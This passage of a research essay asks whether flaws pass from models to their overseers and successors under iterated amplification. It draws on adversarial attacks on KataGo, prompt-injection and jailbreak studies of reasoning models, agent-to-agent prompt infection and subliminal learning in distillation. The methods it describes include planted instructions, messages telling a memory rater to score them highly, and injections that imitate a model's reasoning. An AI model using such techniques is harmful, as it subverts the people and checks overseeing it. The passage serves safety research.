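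More search helps KataGo avoid losing moves. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, each showing KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten at the original 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in two at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, and eight at 500,000. The adversary later trained against opponents that searched more and learned to set deeper traps, so that the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake, up from 6.4. In five positions from games against the fully trained adversary, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

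If each position offers 20 plausible moves, extending a search from six moves to eight raises the number of possible sequences from 64 million to 25.6 billion. KataGo examines only a small share of these sequences, and it uses the network to select them and to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, most of the tree returns the same mistaken estimate until the search reaches the capture itself. In this first step of inheritance, the flaw passes from the network to the overseer.

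A human overseer might have stopped the flaw from passing to the next model, since the mistake is obvious to an amateur who looks at the board. But in iterated amplification, H works mostly from the copies' reports, and here nearly all the copies would report that KataGo was winning.

### The same flaw in other programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other programs playing at superhuman settings. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also handicapped because its search predicted KataGo's moves while the opponent played different ones.

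People can adapt the strategy better than the adversary program can. The team's Go expert learned it from the adversary's game records and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

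An attacker may therefore be able to beat a private program by practising on a freely available one. These programs came from separate projects, so one program having the flaw is not enough to explain why the others have it. A shared training method may produce it afresh each time. In the bookkeeping model, the flaw would then belong partly to b (the new flaws each round adds) as well as to s (the share passed on).

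### Why millions of games did not correct it

One explanation for why the flaw survives is that the search can't detect the danger. KataGo's network learns its moves from the search, so if the search picks a losing move, the network learns that move. The other explanation is that self-play rarely produces the positions that would reveal the mistake. Adding such positions to the training games should improve the network a lot if the main obstacle is a lack of examples, but only a little if it is the search's failure to detect the danger.

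David Wu, who created KataGo, in effect ran this test in December 2022. He spent several hours selecting and adapting positions from the adversary's games, and set about 0.08% of KataGo's training games to start from them. Five months later, the original adversary's win rate against KataGo without search had fallen from 100% to about 6%. When KataGo searched with 32 visits per move, the adversary won none of 50 games.

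The lack of examples was therefore probably the main obstacle. Searches the size of those in KataGo's training had failed in all ten test positions, but the network also learns from who won. When a player captures a ring in a training game, the final score contradicts the network's estimate, and training corrects the estimate. Later searches use the corrected estimate and choose better moves. Iterated amplification has no final score of this kind. If its overseer answers a question wrongly, giving it more examples of that question may just teach the next model the wrong answer more thoroughly.

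The two explanations also reinforce each other. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so neither has any reason to aim for a ring. If one forms by chance, both sides underestimate the danger to it, and the game may end without exposing the error. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, likewise suspect that playing only an identical opponent discourages exploration. An overseer could similarly miss flaws that it shares with a model built from the same copies.

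The cyclic adversary, an opponent trained separately from KataGo, found the flaw within about 1 million training games, less than 2% as many as KataGo had played. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

Wu suspects that the network passes information around a ring of stones without detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points several times and overestimate how much room the ring has. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this error inside the network by comparing positions that differed in a single stone, which either completed a ring or broke it. The clearest differences were in a few channels of the 26th layer, and a version trained on ring positions differed from the old one mainly in the same channels. This modestly supports the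 hope that inspectors can find flaws by studying a network's internals, but the researchers knew where to look only because they already had an attack.

### Attempts to train the flaw away

Wu's repair worked against the original adversary but not against a renewed attack. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. It still captured rings, though in a slightly different way. The extra training used about half as much computation as the original adversary's training but produced a lower win rate, so the repair had increased the computation needed for a successful attack.

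Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly by training new adversaries against each defended program rather than relying on earlier attacks.

They began with KataGo's official versions, whose developers kept adding hand-made positions to its training as players discovered new kinds of ring. The December 2023 version had trained on such positions for a year, but one new adversary still beat it with rings. Another used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. Against the May 2024 version, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other attack's fell from 91% to 0% at 512. But an adversary that built larger, oblong rings won 56% of games against the May version even at 65,536 visits.

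The second defence resembled the repair loop that Christiano and Hubinger describe. Starting from the 2022 version of KataGo, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against that adversary at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But a ninth adversary, trained against the final version, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play, and the undefended KataGo won 66% of games against the final version.

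For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Through self-play alone, they trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players, but it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits and 78% to a retrained one at 65,536 visits. They also cite another team's hybrid of the two types, which was more robust but still vulnerable.

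The table gives the adversaries' win rates, with the number of visits that the defending program used for each move.

| Program under attack | Attack | With less search | With more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 91% at 512 | Falls sharply |
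| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large rings | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

The last row is the best evidence here for the optimists. This adversary had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo and used less than 5% of the final version's training computation. It won four games in five against a superhuman program, but almost always lost when the program searched eight times as much. The win rate of another separately trained ring attack fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. The passing trick and the two-stone trick also stopped working or became much less effective as search increased, so extra search seems to filter out many flaws that an attacker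 can find with little computation.

The defended program was still far from secure at 4,096 visits. The ninth adversary won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, though like the other two it had trained only against searches of up to 512. An adversary's progress in training is also hard to predict. The original one improved little for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. An attack may therefore fail against deep search only because that particular adversary's training stalled.

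Tseng and colleagues also compared how much extra search KataGo needed to beat these attacks with how much it needed to beat a copy of itself. It needed more against the strongest adversaries, even though they were otherwise poor players. If a program could correct its own mistakes by searching longer, a weak opponent with one trick should have been easier to beat than an equal.

Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks by training adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to defend against known attacks took only 282. What KataGo learned from one kind of ring carried over poorly to others, although people who can beat one kind can generally beat them all. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, and that methods that find attacks with less compute would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes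 one such method, MADRID, which searches, without training a new adversary, for situations where a game-playing system fails. It works with many kinds of system, but a defence also requires the program to learn something general from each failure.

### What later networks inherited

While training the vision transformer, Tseng and colleagues twice replaced the network with a larger one. Each new network started with random parameters and learned from its predecessor's games before playing any of its own, which is close to distillation into a fresh model. The ring flaw disappeared when the new network took over, because a random network lacks the behavior that the attack exploits, but it came back quickly while the network was learning from the old games. The flaw can therefore return without reusing the old parameters.

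The new network may have inherited the flaw, or the old games may have contained too few rings to teach it better. The first, smallest transformer had developed the flaw without a teacher. To tell copying from rediscovery, the experimenters would have needed a similar teacher without the flaw, but every program they attacked had it. The practical result for developers is much the same either way, because a new network that learns from the old one's games has the same weakness.

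The nine rounds of adversarial training give clearer evidence that old flaws persist. Training for each version of KataGo started from the previous version's parameters, and the ninth adversary could beat every version in the series. Its variant of the attack was new, but the weakness it exploited had apparently been there from the start, and nine rounds of training had not fixed it. Adversarial training of the injury filter also left old flaws unrepaired.

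Other flaws change from one version to the next. Wang and colleagues trained separate adversaries against an earlier and a later version of KataGo, and each did better against the version it had trained on, even when the other version was the weaker player. As the passing adversary specialised in the later version, its win rate against the earlier one fell to about 22%. This resembles the case in the bookkeeping model where most flaws vanish within a few rounds but a few always carry over.

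It is harder to tell whether the durable flaws also accumulate. As the vision transformer grew stronger, it became more vulnerable to the original ring attack, and so did a convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison. This fits the pessimists' view, but the attack was designed for strong programs, and weak ones may escape it by luck. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with a forerunner of the ring attack, which targeted large groups of stones that were usually not rings. An early version of KataGo often saved its group with defensive moves that a better player would consider wasteful. If weak programs escape the ring attack in the same way, a program that learns to stop wasting moves loses this protection and can become more vulnerable even if training has added no new flaws.

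## Whether longer reasoning and more copies make language models harder to attack

KataGo's search consults one network thousands of times before each move. A reasoning model similarly writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies. In both cases one model sees the whole input throughout, so longer reasoning is a form of amplification without Christiano's splitting. Researchers have also combined several copies of a model, or several different models, which is closer to H's team of assistants. Experiments with longer reasoning and with combined models both test the first link, from a flawed model to the overseer, by measuring how many attacks on a fast model still work on a slower system built from it.

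### OpenAI's experiments with reasoning time

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not train the models against the attacks. For each task, they varied the attacker's effort and how long the models reasoned, and measured how often the attacks succeeded.

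In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. One method filled the space with many examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases the success rate rose at first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern. Instructions planted in a web page the model consulted also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough.

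Reasoning helped much less when the rules were vague. A second language model had up to 25 attempts to rephrase requests for harmful information so that they looked innocent, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, since much of the information had legitimate uses and the answers may not have broken the model's rules. That is plausible, but an overseer would have the same difficulty, because H's standards will often be vague and an attacker can word a request so that it seems permitted.

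Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried them at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Attacks from other levels that also worked | Average attempts needed for a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
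| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the attackers' work, about the same gain as three rounds of adversarial training gave the injury filter. The 19% in the last row is close to a direct measurement of the first link, because all 80 of those attacks had beaten the same model when it reasoned less. That figure probably overstates the benefit of reasoning, since an attack that worked once can fail on a second try by chance. The share barely fell after level 3, so some attacks may still work even if the model reasons for longer.

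### Attacks that survive longer reasoning

Altered images were among the attacks that still worked when the model reasoned for longer. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of a set of adversarial images, and still misclassified 39% at the longest reasoning time shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that a model can apply a safety rule only to inputs it represents reasonably well. They compared three image-reading models that had received different amounts of adversarial training. They altered an image over 300 steps to make each model produce a chosen sentence, then scored how unlikely the model still was to produce it (higher is safer).

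Telling the most robust model to ignore text in the image raised its score from 12.4 to 21.1. The same instruction made almost no difference to the middle model (7.0 and 7.2) and did not stop the attack on the least robust one. Longer reasoning similarly did little for one larger model until McDonald and colleagues trained its image-reading part to resist attacks. These results give some experimental support, at least for images, to Christiano's requirement that the first agent already be fairly secure.

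Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 openly available reasoning models. They controlled the length of reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. The prompt had told it to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning seems to have helped it follow that instruction. Longer reasoning made little difference on openly harmful requests, where the difficulty is deciding what counts as harmful. Another model, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

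The result reversed when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning instead of the final answer. In one model, the share of reasoning chains free of the attacker's content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the chains grew longer. If each token has a probability p of being harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each reasoning token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Wu and colleagues point out that this often does no damage when the attacker cares only about the final answer, but it matters more if the model can act while it reasons. When they let models make simulated calls to outside software during reasoning, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87%. An amplified overseer resembles this case because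 its copies read and act on one another's intermediate messages.

Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. At all but the lowest level of reasoning, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in the typical case, apparently because the model was stuck in unproductive loops. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that planted text imitating the target model's style of reasoning succeeded up to 50% of the time in tasks where similar ordinary attacks never succeeded.

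### Results on newer models

Later results conflict even on whether reasoning helps. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models in conversations where they were pressured over several turns. Most resisted better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that one model followed planted instructions more often in nearly every test when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to have improved its ability to carry out the attacker's task but not to detect the attack.

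The largest comparison of recent models comes from a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through planted text, and 8,648 succeeded. When the organisers later reran a selection of the successful attacks, the model Kimi K2 fell for 30% of them with reasoning on and 35% with reasoning off. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which reasoning had a marginal benefit for one model and a negligible one for another.

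Results from Anthropic's own tests are similarly mixed. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of one of the company's safety reports, single attacks on Claude Mythos Preview in computer-use tasks succeeded 0.43% of the time with extended reasoning and 0.39% with standard reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 12.0% and 14.4%. The 31.5% in the title of VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* is for Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning on. Extra safeguards reduced it to 0.5%. No attacks succeeded with reasoning off, but if that result also depended on the safeguards, turning reasoning off made a difference of only half a percentage point.

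The differences between models are much larger than most of these effects. In the 2026 competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most robust model and 8.5% against the least robust. Training probably explains more of that range than reasoning time does, since models of similar ability differed widely in robustness.

Success rates for fixed attacks can also understate how vulnerable a model is. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested two reasoning models against standard attacks and against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The standard attacks succeeded 12% and 30% of the time, while the trained attacker succeeded 94% and 97% of the time. Reasoning alone therefore gave these models little protection against an attacker that adapted. Additional training to make the models respond consistently cut the trained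 attacker's success rate to 1% or less.

The amount of computation an attacker needs would be a better measure of security. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) estimates how much is needed for a 50% chance of success. One method needed about 20 times as much computation against a model with 14 times as many parameters as a small one, while another needed only 2.7 times as much. Much of the 20-fold increase may come from the extra computation needed to run the bigger model. Christiano wanted each round of security amplification to multiply the difficulty of an attack, and these results suggest that the multiple could depend heavily on the method of attack.

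### Voting and shared errors

Voting among copies can't stop an attack that reliably defeats every copy, but many attacks on language models are less reliable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, some failed. For the more robust Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. A vote would therefore block some attacks, but it would make an attack that usually works more likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues described the security effects of voting over several reasoning chains as "largely unexplored".

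Different models could in principle correct one another, but less so if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they do, using thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, an overseer made of several kinds of model may therefore gain less from the variety. However, these were ordinary mistakes, and an attacker may not be able to trigger a mistake that two models share.

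In the 2026 competition, organisers took the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and reran them on the other models. The attacks worked on 44–81% of tries against each one. None of the selected attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A group of models would therefore filter out many easy attacks, but attacks that beat its strongest member would often beat the rest too. One family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 test scenarios. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have made the weaknesses look more widely shared than they are.

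Voting works much better against flaws that only some of the models have. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation (2026)* tested a vote among 20 models, each trained on a different part of a partly poisoned dataset. In the best case, the attacker's success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the group. As with consensus sampling, identical copies of one model would not get this benefit.

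How a system combines its members also affects its robustness. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) proves that a majority vote withstands small changes to an input if most members withstand them and agree on the answer. But *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model reading images through several components was only as robust as the weakest one. H's position resembles the second arrangement when each copy reports on a different part of a question. If one copy wrongly reports that a lease contains nothing unusual, the reports on the rent and the commute don't outvote it.

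### Hiding parts of the input

No full test of meta-execution on language models seems to exist. The nearest experiment, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), compared how much a model's accuracy fell under three ways of reasoning when the prompt included a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer.

| Method | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
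|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 21.3 |
| Subquestions answered in one shared context | 29.1 |
| Subquestions answered in separate contexts | 9.2 |

Splitting the question increased the damage from the hint when the model could still see the hint while answering the parts. Answering the parts in isolation removed more than half of the damage, as Christiano's argument predicts. But the hint was a simple remark that nobody had optimised to survive splitting, and the model still had to read the whole question to divide it up, unlike in meta-execution.

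*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) also uses isolation, to defend systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The defence divides the documents into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. If an attacker controls one of ten documents and each group contains one document, nine answers are unaffected. The combining step needs protection too, because a bad answer can contain an attack on the model that reads it. One version therefore keeps only keywords that appear in many of the answers.

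This relies on several documents containing the same information. A lease may mention a ruinous charge in only one clause. If ten copies of the model each read a tenth of the lease and vote on whether their part contains such a charge, nine will correctly vote no and outvote the one that found it. Meta-execution avoids this mistake by combining the reports instead of counting them, but then one corrupted report can change the answer.

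### Whether a bad message spreads

Saunders's worry that one corrupted copy could corrupt others has some support from simulations. *Agent Smith* (2024) models a population of AI agents that pair off at random in each round, with one member of each pair asking the other a question. A harmful input passes from an infected questioner to its partner with probability β, and an infected agent recovers with probability γ. If c is the share of agents infected, the change in c over one round is approximately

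βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The infection dies out if β, the share of exposures that infect an agent, is at most twice γ, the share of infected agents that recover in each round. Otherwise, the infected share of the population settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, if 80% of exposures infect an agent and 10% of infected agents recover in each round, three quarters of the population ends up infected. If half recover in each round instead, the infection dies out.

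Iterated amplification has one large advantage over such a population, because each question can go to a fresh copy that remembers nothing. A corrupted copy reports to the copy that consulted it and then stops. But if the report corrupts its reader, that reader may consult dozens of fresh copies and corrupt them too. Whether the corruption dies out depends on how many other copies each corrupted copy corrupts on average, and nobody seems to have measured that number in a large tree of questions.

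A shared memory would weaken the advantage of fresh copies. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), a harmful message spread through simulated groups of agents from a single starting point. *Prompt Infection* also tested a model that rated the importance of each memory, and these ratings determined what the agents would read again later. When the message included an instruction to rate it highly, GPT-4o gave it the maximum score of 10 every time. Christiano's proposal to store past failures for later copies to consult would need protection against this kind of message.

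### The share that survives amplification

Dividing an attack's success rate on the slower system by its success rate on the faster one gives a rough estimate of the first link. The results vary greatly with the kind of flaw.

| Attack | Change to the system | Share of attack success remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in a document (QwQ-32B) | Much longer reasoning | about 38% |
| Misleading hint | Separate contexts instead of ordinary reasoning | about 43% |
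| Adversarial images (o1) | Much longer reasoning | about 85% |
| Attacks from the 2026 competition (Kimi K2) | Reasoning turned on | about 86% |
| Openly harmful requests (Qwen3-8B) | Much longer reasoning | about 100% |

Amplification seems to remove flaws best when the model already has the right rule but fails to apply it. It helps much less when the model misreads the input or the rule itself is unclear, and these flaws probably pass to the overseer mostly unchanged. Simulated tool use doesn't fit in the table, because the extra reasoning created failures that the fast model didn't have.

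All of these shares come from attacks that people had already found or written. An attacker who searches again after each round will concentrate on the attacks that still work, so how much harder the search becomes matters more than these shares. OpenAI's human attackers needed about twice as many attempts against the longest reasoning as against the shortest. That gain would multiply from round to round only if each new model kept it after learning to answer without the long reasoning, and the next overseer doubled the difficulty again.

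## Whether distillation copies a teacher's flaws

Distillation determines how many of the overseer's flaws the next model acquires, and how much of any security the overseer has gained by thinking for longer. The training examples are mostly ordinary questions, so they rarely include the teacher failing under attack. Even so, students often acquire some of their teachers' weaknesses. How much they acquire depends heavily on the student's starting parameters, the choice of training examples, and how much of the teacher's output the student learns from.

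### Fragile patterns in the data

Even networks with no common teacher often share adversarial inputs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced many adversarial images to patterns that genuinely predict the right label but that a tiny alteration can reverse. Suppose each image x has a label y of +1 or −1, and a feature f assigns a number to each image. The feature is useful if

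average of y · f(x) > 0

A feature is robust if its average correlation with the correct label stays positive after an attacker alters every image in the most damaging way permitted. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish robust features from fragile ones, so separate networks learn many of the same fragile features.

To test whether the fragile patterns that adversarial inputs exploit are useful for classification, Ilyas and colleagues altered each image in a training set slightly, so that an ordinary classifier would put it in another class. They then labeled the image as that class, which looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained on these images still did well on ordinary test images with correct labels, so the fragile patterns contained enough information to learn the task. Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial inputs can have other causes, and another researcher has constructed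 some that exploit no useful pattern. Separate networks are probably less likely to share flaws of that kind.

In distillation, the student learns to predict the teacher's answers, not the truth. Any pattern the teacher relies on is therefore useful to the student, even if the teacher is wrong to rely on it. Suppose leases from large letting agencies rarely contain unusual clauses, and A0 relies on the agencies' style of wording. That style might indicate an ordinary lease 90% of the time. If A0 reports nothing unusual whenever it sees the style, the style predicts A0's reports 100% of the time, so A1 has more reason to rely on it than A0 did. An overseer that checks leases clause by clause would weaken the link between style and answers, because its own answers would depend less on style.

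Another of the 2019 experiments resembles distillation. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that one classifier used, then trained new networks on them in the ordinary way. The new networks became fairly robust if that classifier was robust, and had almost no robustness if it was an ordinary one. The result was the same when the new network had a different architecture, so a model that shapes the training data can pass on its robustness, or lack of it, to a quite different network.

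### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, tells the teacher that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and the experimenters discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. The student, another copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without the system prompt. Afterwards, it often names cats when asked for its favourite animal.

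*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed 23–38% of the number lists. Each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Code and written reasoning also transmitted traits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students of an owl-loving teacher mention owls in answers to everyday questions as well as questions about favourites.

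Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this. As Vo and colleagues state it, if teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training objective. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric version. Let the shared starting parameters be θ, and let the teacher's be θ + εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is the distance. If training moves the student by a small step δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

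|δ|² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

A small step therefore brings the student closer to the teacher whenever δ · Δ is positive, which means the step points partly in the direction that produced the teacher.

Imitating a teacher tends to move a student's parameters in the direction the teacher's moved, if both models started from the same parameters. Suppose both start at θ and training moves the teacher to θ + εΔ, where ε is small. Suppose also that the model outputs a single number, and the vector g records how much that number changes with each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about ε(g · Δ). Gradient descent on the squared error moves the student by a positive multiple of ε(g · Δ)g. The dot product of that step with Δ is a positive multiple of ε(g · Δ)², which can't be negative, so the step doesn't move the student against Δ. This holds for any input, including a list of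 numbers. If the student starts somewhere other than θ, much of the difference between the two outputs is unrelated to Δ, and the argument fails.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's text removed the signal. In iterated amplification, H combines the copies' reports into a final answer, and this rewriting would probably remove much of any such signal. But a model may imitate H to save time, as in the 2018 experiments. If that model comes from the same base as the student, its wording could put a signal back.

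### How dependable the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile product of one training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared when the experimenters trained all the parameters.

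Transfer of the preference also depended on the system prompt. The base model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. At rank 32, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned them in 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

Later work disputes part of this. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites a finding that the effect occurs at every LoRA rank once the experimenter adjusts the learning rate and the amount of data. The finding doesn't show what happens when developers train all the parameters, as they may well do when building a new generation of models.

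A shared starting model isn't always necessary either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method for selecting examples from an existing preference dataset, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. The selected examples made several different student models more sycophantic or misaligned. Because the examples were selected to have that effect, the result is better evidence about deliberate attacks than about accidents.

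### From a preference to a weakness

A fondness for owls influences a teacher's answers to many questions, but a vulnerability may have no effect until an attacker finds the right input. This difference could matter a lot for whether the trait passes to the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a steering vector, a constant push in one direction on the model's internal activity. Such a push affects nearly all of the teacher's output, so almost any data the teacher generates will contain traces of it. A flaw that appears only on certain inputs may leave no trace in data generated from other inputs.

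Some weaknesses do act as a constant push. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two models' tendency to refuse harmful requests by subtracting a single direction from their internal activity. They trained students from the same model families on the weakened models' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, then tried 100 harmful requests on teachers and students. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and the share of the teacher's increase that appeared in the student, measured against a control student trained on answers from the unmodified teacher.

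| Model | Strength of the change | Teacher | Student | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | None | 1% | 2% | – |
| Llama-2 | 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2 | 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 | 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 4% | 6% | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Llama-2 student stayed nearly as safe as its control until the teacher was badly compromised, but the Qwen student steadily became less safe. A general loss of caution can therefore pass through harmless answers, and inspecting those answers for harmful content would not prevent it. König and colleagues did not test random changes of the same size, so some of the effect may come from learning from a disrupted teacher rather than specifically from the loss of refusals.

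The student's weakness may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to express a trait related to the teacher's. If weaknesses transfer in the same way, a developer who tests A1 only for A0's known flaws could miss a related one.

### Attacks that work on both models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, examined which models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They tried 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 models from three families. They measured how similar two models were by taking 10,000 harmless prompts and checking whether each prompt had the same nearest neighbors in both models' representations. The more similar the models were, the better a jailbreak's strength against one predicted its success against the other, and the prediction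 was not poor for any highly similar pair.

The experimenters then used distillation to make models more alike. In three experiments, they trained a student from one model family on a teacher from another, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. Agreement between a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 is complete agreement. In all three experiments, jailbreaks that were strong against the student worked better on the teacher after distillation than before.

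This is good evidence that distillation increases the overlap between two models' flaws, but Angell and colleagues measured how often attacks on the student also work on the teacher. Inheritance would require attacks on the teacher to work on the student. The two rates can differ widely. If a teacher has 100 flaws and its student has ten of them and no others, every attack on the student works on the teacher, but only a tenth of the attacks on the teacher work on the student.

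Transfer from student to teacher also matters when A0 helps the overseer inspect A1, because an input that fools A1 is more likely to fool A0 too if A1 learned from A0's answers. Distillation could therefore make inspection less effective even if A1 had fewer flaws than A0.

Models that share a base can share flaws because they reuse its parameters. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested whether a base model's internal representations reveal which jailbreaks will work on models fine-tuned from it. In the Llama-2 family, about 75% of predictions were correct for a descendant not used to train the predictor.

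### Hidden triggers

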